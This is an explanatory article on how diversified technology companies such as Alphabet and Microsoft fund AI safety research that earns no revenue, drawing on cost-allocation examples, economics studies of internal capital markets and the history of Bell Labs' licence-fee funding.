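# How diversified technology companies pay for safety research that earns no revenue

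## How a company pays for research that brings in no revenue

A cross-subsidy is the use of profit from one part of a company to cover the costs of another part that does not pay for itself. Large technology companies such as Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX fund many kinds of work this way, including AI safety research, which seldom has a paying customer of its own. A small part of the money they earn from advertising, software, cloud computing or satellite internet goes to this research. How secure the researchers are depends partly on how the company records their cost, because that determines which managers see it and have a reason to complain.

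AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause harm and how their developers can prevent it. Some researchers test a model before release to find out whether it would help a user carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Others work on interpretability, tracing the calculations inside a model to learn how it arrives at an answer. Others look for ways to supervise a system whose output is too long or too difficult for people to check unaided. Testing before release is close to ordinary product work, while interpretability research may have no product that would use it. The question of who pays is much the same for security research, which looks for software flaws that attackers could exploit, and for research on harm to users.

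### The diversified company and its headquarters

A diversified company, or multidivision firm, runs two or more lines of business under one headquarters. The form is common. Dai, Giroud and colleagues (2024), in *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, cite an estimate from 2002 that such firms produce about three-fourths of US manufacturing output. (The figure is old and leaves out software and advertising, so it only gives a rough idea of the scale.)

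Headquarters collects what each division earns from its customers after costs and decides which divisions and teams may spend it. Economists call this an internal capital market. Unlike a bank, headquarters also runs the divisions it funds. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, argued that these control rights allow it to practise "winner-picking", moving funds from one project to another as their prospects change. A chief executive can therefore start a research team that earns no revenue without persuading a lender that it will ever repay anything, but can also take the money back at the next budget round.

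Winner-picking assumes that headquarters can compare the likely returns of competing projects, an assumption that fits safety research badly. In the traditional procedure described in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, lower-level managers propose projects and headquarters selects among them. A product manager can include a sales forecast in the proposal, but a safety team's manager has no sales to forecast and so depends on how senior people judge the work. The same study reports that top managers do draw on their own expertise and other nonfinancial information when they allocate capital.

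Economists often treat cross-subsidy as a fault. Dai and colleagues use the established term "corporate socialism" for the case in which stronger divisions support weaker ones. They draw on the explanation that managers of weak divisions lobby headquarters for more money, and headquarters may find it best to tilt the budget towards them so that they spend less effort on lobbying. In their model, this lowers the value of the firm. The result does not apply directly to a safety team, because both divisions in the model earn operating revenue in proportion to their capital. A safety team earns none, and any benefit to the company appears as smaller losses or larger sales elsewhere.

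A research unit that has a budget but is not expected to earn revenue is usually called a cost centre, as are payroll and legal departments. A business that sells something at a loss is in a different position. Alphabet's Other Bets segment, a group of smaller businesses that includes the driverless-taxi company Waymo, had revenue of $1.5 billion and an operating loss of $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Alphabet's annual accounts. Google's profits cover that loss, so Other Bets receives a cross-subsidy, but its managers have customers and can aim to break even one day. The manager of a cost centre cannot aim to break even, so the only number to argue about each year is the size of the budget.

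### Two meanings of "unprofitable"

People who call safety research unprofitable may mean that it earns no revenue, or they may mean that it brings the company no benefit at all. The first claim is usually true and the second usually is not. A company can gain from safety research in several ways without selling it:

- A company that finds a fault before release avoids repairing it afterwards, along with possible damages, fines and lost sales.
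- Some customers and regulators want test results before they will buy a system or allow it on the market. A company with nobody able to run the tests may have to delay the sale.
- Customers who fear that a system will leak their data or act outside its instructions buy less of it. Good safety work can reassure them, although good publicity about thin safety work may reassure them nearly as well.
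- Some engineers prefer to work for a company that takes safety seriously, so a safety team may help with hiring, including for jobs that have nothing to do with safety.

Other benefits go to people who pay nothing. When researchers publish a method for testing models, rival developers can use it free of charge. Researchers who change jobs take their know-how along. The public gains most of all from an accident that does not happen, since many of the people it would have hurt were never the company's customers and might never have recovered their losses from it. Rivals gain from that too, because a serious accident at one developer can damage trust in all of them. (This also gives a company a selfish reason to share safety methods: it suffers when its competitors are careless.)

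A safety team can earn no revenue and still be worth more than it costs, as some invented figures show. Suppose a team costs 40 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident that would cost the company 1,500 million from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is 2% of 1,500 million, or 30 million. If the team's test results also win contracts that bring in 15 million of profit, the team is worth 45 million to the company. The other divisions still fund the team, so "cross-subsidy" accurately describes the cash flow, but the company as a whole expects to gain more than it spends.

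Without the contracts, the team is worth 30 to the company and costs 40, so a company that counted only its own gains would close it. If the same accident would also cost outsiders 2,000, the team saves them an expected 40 a year, and its total value to everyone is 70. Closing it would save the company 10 but leave everyone, including the company, 30 worse off in total. In general, if *c* is the cost of the team, *b* the benefit to the company and *e* the benefit to everyone else, a self-interested company will keep the team when *b* is greater than *c*. When *b* is less than *c* but *b* + *e* is greater than *c*, the team is worth its cost overall, but it survives only if somebody in charge is willing to spend shareholders' money on other people's safety, or if a law or a promise obliges the company to do so.

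In real companies nobody knows *b* precisely. Accountants do not record accidents that did not happen, and no one can directly observe a fall in risk from 3% to 1%. The accounts therefore cannot show whether the team pays for itself, and executives can argue that it does or does not, depending on whether they want to keep it or cut it.

### Three ways to charge for the same team

There are broadly three ways for a company to pay for a research team that earns no revenue. Headquarters can spread the cost over the divisions as an internal charge. The team can sell its services to the rest of the company under a cost-plus contract, which covers its costs plus a margin. Or headquarters can pay from a central budget without charging the divisions.

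In another example with invented figures, a group has two divisions. Division A makes a profit of 200 on revenue of 600, and Division B makes 50 on revenue of 400. The safety team costs 40, and without it the group would make a profit of 250.

If the company charges each division in proportion to revenue, division A pays 60% of the cost (24) and division B pays 40% (16). A's profit falls 12%, from 200 to 176, and B's falls 32%, from 50 to 34. B loses a larger share of its profit because its margins are thinner.

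Under a cost-plus contract with a margin of 10%, the team bills the divisions 44. If they share the bill by revenue, A pays 26.4 and B pays 17.6, and their profits drop to 173.6 and 32.4. The team has revenue of 44 and costs of 40, so it reports a profit of 4. This doesn't make the group richer, because accountants cancel sales between its parts when they add up the group's results. Group revenue stays at 1,000.

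With a central budget, A reports 200 and B reports 50, the same as they would without the team. The team's cost of 40 appears on a separate line for headquarters.

| | Division A's profit | Division B's profit | Team and headquarters | Group profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety team | 200 | 50 | 0 | 250 |
| Charge by revenue | 176 | 34 | 0 | 210 |
| Cost-plus contract, 10% margin | 173.6 | 32.4 | +4 | 210 |
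| Central budget | 200 | 50 | −40 | 210 |

Group profit before tax is 210 under every method, but different methods give different managers a reason to object. This matters because companies use divisional profit to make decisions. For example, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, uses each segment's operating profit to allocate resources in the yearly plan, mainly by comparing results with the plan.

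With a charge by revenue, the manager of B has the strongest complaint, because the charge takes nearly a third of B's profit and B may see little of the benefit in the same year's accounts. If headquarters charged by profit instead, A would pay 32 and B would pay 8, which is 16% of profit for each. The manager of A would then have the strongest complaint, because A's bill would rise by 8 for the same service. Charging by benefit received would be fairer than either method, if anyone could measure the benefit.

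The charge is compulsory because, if payment were voluntary, each manager could act sensibly and the team could still lose its funding. Suppose the team's benefit of 45 is split between the divisions, with 27 going to A and 18 to B. Both gain under the revenue-based charge, since A pays 24 and B pays 16. If payment were voluntary, though, B would do best to let A pay for everything, and A would not spend 40 to receive 27. Headquarters can prevent this because it has the authority to collect from both.

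A cost-plus contract leads to different complaints. The divisions pay 4 more than the team costs, and they may reasonably ask what they get for it. The team's profit is 10% of its spending, so if costs rise to 50, the profit rises to 5 whether or not the research has improved. The profit is therefore not evidence that anyone values the work, especially when the team's parent company is its only possible buyer.

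Companies use these contracts largely because a research team may belong to a separate legal company, often in another country. Tax authorities examine the price that one unit of a group charges another, called a transfer price, because it determines which country can tax the profit. Several countries have sent Alphabet tax assessments that seek to adjust its transfer prices. The parent company often signs the contract and bears the cost itself. In the example, A and B would then report 200 and 50, the team would report a profit of 4, and headquarters would carry a cost of 44. A laboratory can therefore report a profit without outside customers, as the British AI laboratory DeepMind did after years of losses under Google's ownership.

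Paying for the research from a central budget gives neither division manager a reason to complain, but the cost then concerns the finance chief, shareholders who read the accounts, and the heads of other central departments who want the same money. Central funding also makes the divisions look slightly more profitable than they are if they depend on research they don't pay for.

### What companies actually do

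Companies mix these methods. Alphabet manages its data centres and offices centrally and charges its segments for them, generally by usage, headcount or revenue. It does not charge them for certain shared AI research, including the staff pay and computing costs of developing its general AI models. It reports those costs under "Alphabet-level activities", a line called "Corporate Costs, Unallocated" until recently, according to Alphabet's *Financial Statements Glossary*.

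That line showed a loss of $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. The 2025 loss was about 11.5% of the combined earnings of the company's segments. In the first half of 2026 the loss reached $11.2 billion, according to Alphabet (2026), against $6.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Besides shared AI research, the line includes philanthropy, finance and legal departments, some fines and the cost of redundancies. Alphabet does not publish the split, so an outside reader cannot work out what the company spends on shared AI research, let alone on safety.

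Microsoft spreads operating expenses for AI infrastructure and training over its three business segments, generally in proportion to gross margin, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what the company sold. Its segment managers therefore see part of these costs in their own results, whereas Alphabet keeps much of the corresponding cost at the corporate level. This suggests that different people in the two companies would welcome a cut in research spending, but it does not show that either company funds safety research more generously.

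How much the funding method affects a research team's survival is harder to establish, but some experienced managers think it matters a good deal. In the Innovation Research Interchange's *Types of R&D Organization*, an undated forum for people who run corporate research, Dan Abramowicz of the packaging company Crown Holdings warned that a central research budget "becomes a visible target" when a company has to make large cuts. He thought money from several divisions was steadier, as a diversified investment portfolio is. But he also warned that researchers who depend on divisions may turn to short-term work and spend too much effort attracting money. Another contributor, Dave Kashdan, described central laboratories that lose touch with the business and earn the nickname "ivory tower". He said divisional laboratories can look very productive for a few years while they use up the company's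 stock of ideas.

These are opinions from a handful of managers, mostly at industrial companies, and none of them was discussing AI safety. Abramowicz's point about steady funding from divisions probably applies least well to safety research, because it assumes that each division wants something from the laboratory. A better coating for drinks cans clearly benefits the cans division, but lowering the risk of a rare accident offers each division a small and uncertain gain, and each would prefer the others to pay for it. His warning about central budgets seems to apply to safety research with little change.

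Several contributors to the Innovation Research Interchange forum preferred a mixture of central and divisional funding. One described how Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, had moved from central to wholly divisional research by 2000 and later to a split of roughly 60% for the businesses and 40% for the corporate centre. A company could divide AI safety work similarly, with product divisions paying for the tests their own releases need and headquarters paying for research that may take years. The main weakness of any mixture is that responsibilities can be unclear, which Abramowicz noted could lead to gaps or duplication. A gap in safety testing could be harmful.

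### Money, posts and compute

Companies ration a research team's hiring and computing capacity as well as its budget. Different managers often control each of these, so a team can have plenty of one and too little of another.

A safety team with money but no open positions cannot hire, though it may be able to pay contractors or fund university researchers. If it has staff but lacks compute, it can write theory and study small models, but it cannot run large experiments on the company's newest systems, which may be the ones that most need study. An announcement that a company has doubled its safety budget or staff is therefore not enough to determine how much research the team can do.

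Computing is a particular problem because a team with the budget for it can't always get it. Suppose the safety team in the example planned to spend 15 of its 40 on computing. If the people who run the data centres have already promised every suitable chip to division A's customers for the next six months, the team can't buy any computing with the 15 until then. It will finish the year under budget, and a finance department may conclude that the team needs less money.

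Using chips for safety research can also cost a company revenue it would have earned by renting or selling them, and the budget may not show this loss. When supply is short, a chip that a safety researcher uses for a week is unavailable to paying customers for that week. Google Cloud, the part of Alphabet that rents computing to other businesses, had revenue of $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $13.6 billion a year earlier. Alphabet lists the availability of supply among the factors that affect this revenue. In the same quarter it began to record revenue from selling systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, to customers who run them on their own premises.

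The internal price of compute can understate or overstate the cost of safety research. Suppose the computing that a safety team uses costs 15 to provide, and customers would pay 25 for it. If the data centres charge the team 15, its total cost stays at 40. If they charge the market price, its total cost rises to 50 and the data centres show a surplus of 10, but the company spends the same cash. Whatever the internal price, if a customer is waiting for the chips, the company gives up 25 of revenue by letting the researchers use them. A safety team can therefore become more expensive to the company when demand for AI rises, even if it hires nobody and runs the same experiments.

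## What studies of diversified companies found about funding from within

Economists were studying internal capital markets decades before any company employed AI safety researchers. They disagreed about whether headquarters allocates money better or worse than banks and shareholders would if each division were its own company. They also measured what happens to a unit funded by another unit's profit when that profit falls, which is more directly relevant to a safety team.

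### Winner-picking and lobbying

In Stein's argument for winner-picking, managers like to run large businesses. Outside investors know this but cannot judge individual projects well, so they supply less money than the good projects could use. Headquarters then has a limited sum to divide, and Stein describes its job as "to pick winners and losers" (quoted in Brusco and Panunzi 2005). Suppose (with invented figures) that two divisions could each raise 50 as separate companies, and that an extra unit of money earns 0.30 in one and 0.05 in the other. If headquarters moves 30 from the weaker division to the stronger, the group gains 7.5 without raising more money.

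The case for funding from within depends on headquarters knowing more than outside investors do. Hubbard and Palia (1999), in *A Reexamination of the Conglomerate Merger Wave in the 1960s*, looked for signs of that advantage in 392 acquisitions from 1961 to 1970. Buyers' shareholders gained most when a buyer with ample finance took over a company that was short of it, though the study measured only what investors expected when a deal was announced. Hubbard and Palia attributed this to outsiders in the 1960s having few databases, analysts' reports or large professional investors to rely on. They thought headquarters' advantage had probably shrunk since. Headquarters may keep more of it in safety research than elsewhere, because investors today can learn a lot about a phone business but very little about whether an interpretability project is going well.

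Stein also helped to write the best-known model of how the process goes wrong. In Scharfstein and Stein (2000), *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, a division manager can spend time on productive work or on improving their outside option, for example by accepting needless speaking engagements. At the next budget round the chief executive has to give the manager at least as much as they could get elsewhere:

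*w* + *γθk*(*I*) ≥ *g*(*r*)

Here *w* is cash pay, *I* is the capital the division receives, *θ* is the division's productivity and *θk*(*I*) is what it produces with that capital. The manager enjoys a small fraction *γ* of this output as perks and prestige. On the right, *g*(*r*) is the value of the outside job the manager could get after spending time *r* on self-promotion.

The manager of a strong division already benefits a lot from its output and would lose a lot by neglecting it, so has little reason to spend time on self-promotion. The manager of a weak division has less to lose. Once that manager has an attractive outside offer, the chief executive must raise either the manager's cash pay or the division's capital. Shareholders would prefer a rise in cash pay, which wastes less. The chief executive prefers to give extra capital, because he or she can put unspent wage money to other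 uses and bears only a fraction of the loss from misplaced capital.

Scharfstein and Stein show that the last unit of capital in the strong division can then earn up to 1 + *γ*/*φ* times what it earns in the weak one, or twice as much if *γ* and *φ* are equal. If *γ* were 0.05 and the chief executive bore the whole loss (*φ* = 1), the limit would be only 1.05 times. The misallocation therefore comes mainly from the chief executive's weak incentives, and lobbying alone would not produce it. Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000) found a similar pattern with a different model, in which headquarters favours the weaker division so that it will cooperate in joint work.

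Neither model contains a cost centre, but two of Scharfstein and Stein's points apply to one. They argue that people inside organisations generally prefer to reward cooperation with resources they control rather than cash. A chief executive who wants to keep safety researchers who have offers from rivals might therefore give them more compute or more staff. They also mention "pet" projects, which give the chief executive satisfaction out of proportion to their returns. A safety team that a chief executive funds out of conviction would count as one, and would be at risk when that person left.

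### Oil companies in 1986

To test whether one division's financial results affect another's budget, a researcher needs an event that hurts the first division without changing the second's prospects. The fall in oil prices in 1986 nearly met that condition, because oil companies owned businesses unrelated to oil. Mobil had the department-store chain Montgomery Ward, and Exxon had tried the motor business, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Oil Firms Need to Recall How Quick Fixes Fail*. When prices fell from nearly $32 a barrel, major petroleum companies cut their capital budgets for the year by 23%, according to a survey in the Los Angeles Times' *Capital Outlay Plans Slashed*.

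Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, found that oil companies' non-oil units cut investment significantly more than the median for their industries. Most of the cut fell on units that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985. Lamont concluded that the parts of a company share one supply of cash, so a shock to one part raises the cost of money for the others.

In *Internal Capital Markets and Investment* (1997), Calvin Schnure, an economist at the Federal Reserve, examined the 26 companies in Lamont's sample one by one and doubted that they were short of cash. If a shortage had forced the cuts, cash flow should have fallen by more than investment did. This was true of twelve companies. Of the others, six had higher cash flow than the year before, one increased its investment, and seven cut investment by far more than their cash flow had fallen. DuPont's cash flow rose by more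 than $750 million while its capital spending fell by $309 million. The group's holdings of cash and liquid securities rose by more than a quarter, to $31.5 billion, and more than half of the companies bought back their own shares. Only three met all of Schnure's criteria for a shortage, and one of those, Chevron, held almost three times the usual share of liquid assets for a company of its kind.

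Schnure's objection is a strong argument against the claim that the companies had no choice. He accepts that the non-oil units invested less, but thinks managers cut because the projects looked less profitable. His explanation is more worrying for a subsidised research team. If Lamont is right, a parent with large reserves can keep the team funded through a bad year, but if managers cut for the reason Schnure gives, they may do so despite those reserves because they have changed their minds about what is worth funding.

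### Small divisions and sticky budgets

*An Analysis of Divisional Investment Policies* (Shin and Stulz, 1996) used 16,476 yearly records from 3,000 companies between 1980 and 1992 to relate each division's investment to its own cash flow and to that of the company's other divisions. In companies with five or more divisions, the smallest division's investment rose and fell with the other divisions' cash flow and had no reliable link to its own. The largest division's investment followed its own cash flow, and the other divisions' cash flow had no detectable effect on it.

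Shin and Stulz found no sign that headquarters sent more money to small divisions in promising industries. Their preferred explanation is "bureaucratic rigidity", meaning that each division tends to keep its customary share of the budget whatever its prospects. A unit that usually gets 2% will get 2% whether the budget grows or shrinks. A safety team in that position would grow along with its parent company without having to argue for it, but it would struggle to get a larger share if the systems it studied became dangerous faster than the company grew.

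A small division's funding was much less closely tied to the other divisions' cash in companies that had little debt or whose prospects investors valued highly, presumably because such companies can borrow cheaply when cash runs low. A rich technology company would belong in that group as long as investors thought well of its prospects and its debts stayed small.

### What became of the conglomerates

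Scharfstein (1998), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, looked for the misallocation that the lobbying model predicts. He compared the manufacturing divisions of 165 conglomerates (companies with several unrelated businesses), as they stood in 1979, with independent companies in the same industries. He measured each industry's prospects by Q, the ratio of companies' market value to the value of their assets. Divisions in high-Q industries tended to invest less than their independent peers, while those in low-Q industries tended to do the opposite. This pattern was stronger in small divisions. It was also stronger where top managers owned few shares, as a model that blames the chief executive's incentives would predict.

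By 1994, only 53 of the 165 diversified companies were still independent and diversified. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions, usually the smaller ones, to concentrate on one core business. The remaining 57 had been bought or, in two cases, liquidated. After the sales, the refocused companies' investment came to look more like that of independent firms.

According to Scharfstein and Stein's review of the evidence, Rajan, Servaes and Zingales found the same tilt towards weak lines of business. The tilt was largest where a company's divisions had very different prospects, and the companies that misallocated most tended to trade at the largest discounts on the stock market. Judith Chevalier objected in 1999 that divisions of conglomerates may differ from independent companies in ways the data do not record. Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein answered by following the same divisions before and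 after their parents spun them off. A division's investment responded markedly less to Q while it belonged to the parent. This comparison removes the fixed differences between divisions, though a parent may choose to spin off a division just when its circumstances are changing.

### When outside finance dries up

Both accounts can be true, and their relative importance can change over time. *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation* (Matvos and Seru, 2011) models a headquarters that prefers to even out profits between divisions but can also move money without paying the cost of raising it outside. The paper estimates the strength of each effect from the records of American companies between 1980 and 2006. In an average company with two divisions, headquarters behaved as though the weaker division were 12% more productive than it was and the stronger one 9% less productive.

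Funding divisions from within normally puts diversified companies at a large disadvantage to independent firms. The disadvantage shrinks in a financial crisis, because outside money becomes so expensive. Matvos and Seru measured financial stress by the gap between the interest rate on loans between banks and the rate on short-term US government debt. A gap below one percentage point made little difference to companies' cost of finance. At 1.5 points the cost was almost 50% higher, and at two points it was more than 250% higher. When they put the conditions of 2007 to 2010 into their model, moving money between divisions offset 16% to 30% of the financial stress that companies without an internal capital market would have faced.

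In a more recent model by Dai and colleagues, headquarters considers how risky a division is as well as how productive, and may even spin off a productive division to raise cash. A research team inside a diversified company is therefore better protected against a general shortage of finance than an independent laboratory that must keep raising money from investors, but it is exposed to problems in the parent's other businesses.

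### Inventors inside a larger company

Capital spending is a poor guide to research, so other economists have counted patents instead. Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, asked whether joining a conglomerate makes a company's researchers less inventive. Seru compared companies whose takeovers were completed with companies whose takeovers failed. Both groups had attracted a buyer, so they should be more like each other than like companies nobody tried to buy. Comparing companies that conglomerates bought with all those they did not would mislead if buyers tend to choose companies whose research is already declining.

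The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. In an invented example, if patents fell from 10 a year to 6 at acquired companies and from 10 to 9 at companies whose takeover had collapsed, the estimated effect would be a loss of 3 patents a year. The estimate can be read as the takeover's effect only if deals collapse for reasons unrelated to the target's research. The comparison would understate the damage if some buyers withdrew after discovering that the research was poor, and overstate it if some targets resisted because they expected a good run of inventions.

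Seru found that companies acquired in diversifying mergers produced fewer and less novel innovations afterwards. Most of the drop came from inventors who stayed but became less productive. The effect was larger when the buyer moved money between its divisions more actively. Buyers also shifted research out of the company into alliances and joint ventures. Conglomerates with more novel research tended to let their divisions control research budgets. This fits some industrial managers' warnings about central laboratories, but the correlation does not show that decentralising budgets makes research more original.

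Other researchers have found advantages in large companies. Koh, Wang and You (2020) confirmed that acquired companies became less innovative, but also found that conglomerates got more innovation from each dollar of research spending than single-business companies, while spending less in total. The advantage was greater where the divisions used related technologies or a senior executive coordinated their research. In *Innovation in Business Groups*, Belenzon and Berkovitz (2010) found that European companies belonging to a group were more innovative than standalone ones. A group's members are separate legal companies under common control, so they may keep more independence than divisions do. But groups choose which companies to own, and without a comparison like Seru's with failed takeovers, it is hard to tell whether membership made those companies more innovative.

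Ownership also changes what researchers work on. Bena, Erel and colleagues (2023), in *Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, compared the text of patents by the same lead inventors before and after their employer was bought. After completed mergers, these patents became 28.9% to 46.8% more specific to the work of the buyer's own inventors, relative to a benchmark. Safety researchers who specialise in the parent's models may find faults that outsiders would miss, but their methods may be less useful to others, and they may find it harder to leave.

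Over a longer period, companies have moved away from research with no immediate product. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D*, studied large companies between 1980 and 2006. Over those years, company scientists published less and investors placed less value on scientific research, while the value they placed on patents held steady. These changes coincided with companies narrowing their range of businesses. This indirectly supports the idea that diversified companies are better suited to basic research, since they have more places to use an unexpected discovery. A discovery about AI safety may be useful in any of the parent's products that contain a model, but it rarely leads to a patent.

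### A team that would not appear in the data

Shin and Stulz used segment data, and the rules required companies to report only lines of business that made up at least 10% of sales. Among companies with sales above $1 billion, the smallest division had median assets of $339 million. A safety team with no sales would never appear as a division, so these studies cannot directly show how headquarters treats one. The dependence they measured would probably be stronger for a safety team, because it has no cash flow of its own.

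Capital expenditure buys factories and equipment, while a safety team's budget goes mostly to salaries and compute. A company that has half built a factory has a reason to finish it, but it can reduce a research team's compute within days, and the cut might not appear in its published investment figures.

Patents leave out most of what safety researchers produce, such as published methods and test results that delay a release, so a fall in patents like the one Seru measured would be little evidence of whether a safety team was finding fewer faults. The behaviour behind his result may still occur in safety teams, since researchers who lose control of their budget could well become less productive whether or not they file patents.

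The judgment that an allocation is inefficient is the hardest finding to apply to safety research. Scharfstein makes that judgment by comparing the allocation with what independent companies in the same industry do, and there are hardly any independent safety research companies. The comparison also leaves out benefits to outsiders, so a safety team that is worth its cost only when those benefits are counted would look like the subsidies to weak units that these economists criticise as corporate socialism. Scharfstein found that executives support weak units more readily where they own few shares, but two-thirds of the conglomerates he studied had been sold, broken up or narrowed down within 15 years.

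## Bell Labs: research paid for by a fee on telephone companies

Bell Labs was the research arm of the Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most of the American telephone network until 1984. Its scientists produced the transistor, the laser and the solar cell and won six Nobel prizes, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). Like a safety team, it would not have appeared as a division in the economists' data, because its only large customer outside the group was the US military. Its funding is still well documented, because public regulators had to decide how much of the cost telephone subscribers should pay.

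### Who paid for which work

AT&T wholly or mostly owned about two dozen companies, each of which provided local telephone service in one or more states. It also owned Western Electric, which made the group's equipment, and ran the long-distance network through a department called Long Lines. AT&T and Western Electric set up Bell Labs in 1925 and owned it jointly.

Western Electric paid 57% of the Bell Labs budget in 1982, with 54% going to the design and development of particular products and 3% to work on products under government contract, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Technology R&D* (1985), a report for the US Congress. The operating companies paid 11% for shared computer systems. AT&T paid the remaining 32%, which covered research and systems engineering (planning how the parts of the network should work together). It raised most of that money through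 a fee on the operating companies.

The Office of Technology Assessment put research at about 10% of Bell Labs' budget, counting only projects from which AT&T foresaw no specific short-term benefit. Most of that research was applied. Bell Labs spent over $500 million on non-military research and development in 1974, about 2% of AT&T's gross revenue, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The End of AT&T*. If the 10% share held that year, research cost about $50 million, or 0.2% of revenue.

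Of 110 American companies doing research and development in information technology in 1981, only seven did any basic research. About 25,000 people worked at Bell Labs just before the break-up. The Bell companies had about 1,000 researchers in 1960 and 1,200 in 1981, according to Michael Noll's counts, which the National Research Council cites. The researchers did not have to apply for grants, and Bell Labs let them publish their work, about 2,000 papers a year.

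### The licence contract

The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary RD Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) credits "accounting conventions" with letting AT&T invest heavily in research year after year. For long-term research, the main one was the licence contract between AT&T and each operating company. Each operating company paid a yearly fee and received the results of AT&T's research, the right to use its patents, help with finance, and advice on matters from engineering to accounting. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that about 30% of the fee went to research, which Long Lines also helped fund.

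In about 1979, Buckalew, Czamanski and McDermott traced the fee back to 1902 in *Toward an Analysis of Telephone License Contracts and Measured Rates*, a study for Maryland's regulator.

| Period | Fee paid by each operating company |
|---|---|
| 1902–1925 | 4.5% of gross revenue, including rent for telephones |
| 1926 | 4% |
| 1927 | 2%, after AT&T sold the telephones to the companies |
| 1928–1947 | 1.5% |
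| 1948–September 1974 | 1% |
| From October 1974 | A share of AT&T's actual costs, up to 2.5% of revenue |

AT&T cut the fee in 1926 after public criticism. In 1925 it had collected $30.2 million for services that cost it $26.5 million, and regulators objected to the profit. Much of the next cut reflected only a change in what the fee covered, since the telephone companies no longer rented their telephones.

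The 1% rate lasted 26 years, although AT&T could have charged more. Southwestern Bell's contract set the fee at 2.5%, and AT&T waived everything above 1%, according to Judge Abbott's 1979 ruling for the Kansas Court of Appeals in *Southwestern Bell Telephone Co. v. State Corp. Commission*. Because the fee was a fixed percentage, it grew with telephone revenue, and nobody had to work out each year what the research was worth. AT&T maintained that 1% did not cover its costs, while the National Research Council later thought the income was more than enough to support open-ended research. Both could be right, because AT&T was counting the cost of all the services the fee covered, not just research.

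In October 1974 AT&T replaced the flat rate with what was in effect a cost-plus contract. It billed each company for a share of actual costs plus a return on the money AT&T had invested in providing the services. Payments rose quickly. California's Pacific Telephone paid $24.7 million in 1973 and $69.4 million in 1977. Over the same years the Maryland company's payment rose from 0.9% to 1.8% of its revenue.

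### How the fee reached the telephone bill

State commissions controlled local telephone charges. A commission first worked out how much revenue a company needed:

*R* = *E* + *r* × *B*

Here *R* is the revenue the company may collect, *E* is its operating expenses, *B* is the value of its property and *r* is the rate of return the commission considers fair. The licence fee was part of *E*, so each dollar of it that a commission accepted added a dollar to what subscribers paid. Payments within a group cancel out, so the fee brought new money into the Bell System only when a commission allowed it into *E*.

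A state commission that thought the fee too high could leave part of it out of the costs it used to set telephone rates. In the year to March 1977, AT&T charged Southwestern Bell $3.58 million for its business within Kansas, about 1.7% of revenue. The Kansas commission counted only the old 1%, or $2.06 million. Southwestern Bell still owed the other $1.52 million and had to pay it from profits that belonged to AT&T, its sole owner. AT&T's shareholders therefore paid for that part of the services, as shareholders of an unregulated company would.

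Commissions could do little beyond this. In the late 1940s the Californian regulator told Pacific Telephone to negotiate the fee down to $1.85 million, and AT&T replied that its costs already exceeded the payment (California Public Utilities Commission, 1949). The commission then tried to stop Pacific from paying more than $2.25 million without permission, about $250,000 less than a fee of 1% of revenue. The Supreme Court of California heard Pacific's challenge in 1950 and ruled that the commission could refuse to count an unreasonable expense but could not rewrite the contract or forbid the payment, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979).

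### Whether subscribers should have paid

AT&T argued that the operating companies gained from sharing one laboratory and one set of advisers. John Keith, a Southwestern Bell manager, tried to prove this by listing 531 services and estimating what the company would have spent to provide them itself. He put the saving for Kansas at $3.56 million, but he counted only the advice because he thought it impractical to value everything the fee paid for, including the research. The Kansas commission distrusted his figures. In an earlier case, it had found that his costs included $302,000 for developing a new standard fire extinguisher.

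Darrell Bledsoe, an accountant on the commission's staff, objected that under the new method AT&T could start any project it liked and pass the cost on to subscribers. He thought it impractical to investigate every item and recommended keeping the fee at 1%, only because AT&T had accepted that figure for 26 years. The appeal court upheld the 1% limit in 1979. It ruled that the company had to show the services benefited Kansas subscribers enough to justify a higher fee, and that proof of AT&T's costs was not sufficient. Kentucky and Massachusetts also kept to 1%.

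California's regulators took on the audit that Bledsoe had thought impractical, and two accountants spent about two years on it. One of them, Lloyd Humphrey, concluded that 70.6% of the Bell Labs research and development charged to the operating companies related to products, and that Western Electric should have paid for it.

Competition had made this issue more important. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, began letting customers connect equipment from other manufacturers to the Bell network. Those manufacturers had to cover their research costs through their prices, while telephone subscribers paid for some of Western Electric's research. In 1979 the Californian commission agreed that subscribers should not fund products designed to compete with other companies' equipment.

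If the cost had moved to Western Electric, operating companies would have paid more for equipment. That price would have entered *B*, so subscribers would still have paid over several years, plus a return. But customers who bought a rival's telephone would have stopped paying to develop Western Electric's. When Western Electric had no rivals, the choice between the two methods mattered much less to subscribers.

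Butler (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, wrote that AT&T often held back its own inventions, because as a monopoly it could spread out their introduction to protect its returns. Subscribers could pay for a discovery and then wait years to use it, a drawback of the monopoly that no audit recorded.

### Funding after the break-up

In 1982 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional groups in 1984. AT&T kept Long Lines, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. The licence contract ended, so the local companies no longer paid the fee.

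AT&T replaced the fee with a charge on its own remaining businesses. Its headquarters divided the cost of research among them using a "composite allocator", a formula based on each business's size, number of employees and revenue. The long-distance business paid about half, and the equipment and computer businesses paid the rest. The FCC had to approve the formula to ensure that regulated long-distance charges did not subsidise AT&T's unregulated products.

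AT&T therefore still had a formula and a regulator to approve it, but its customers could now leave. By the end of 1984, rival carriers had taken 15% to 20% of the long-distance market. Charles Brown, AT&T's president, had told the Senate in 1982 that the company did not intend to skimp on basic research. The Office of Technology Assessment found no convincing evidence that innovation would decline, but it was less sure about basic research, which might not pay off for many years.

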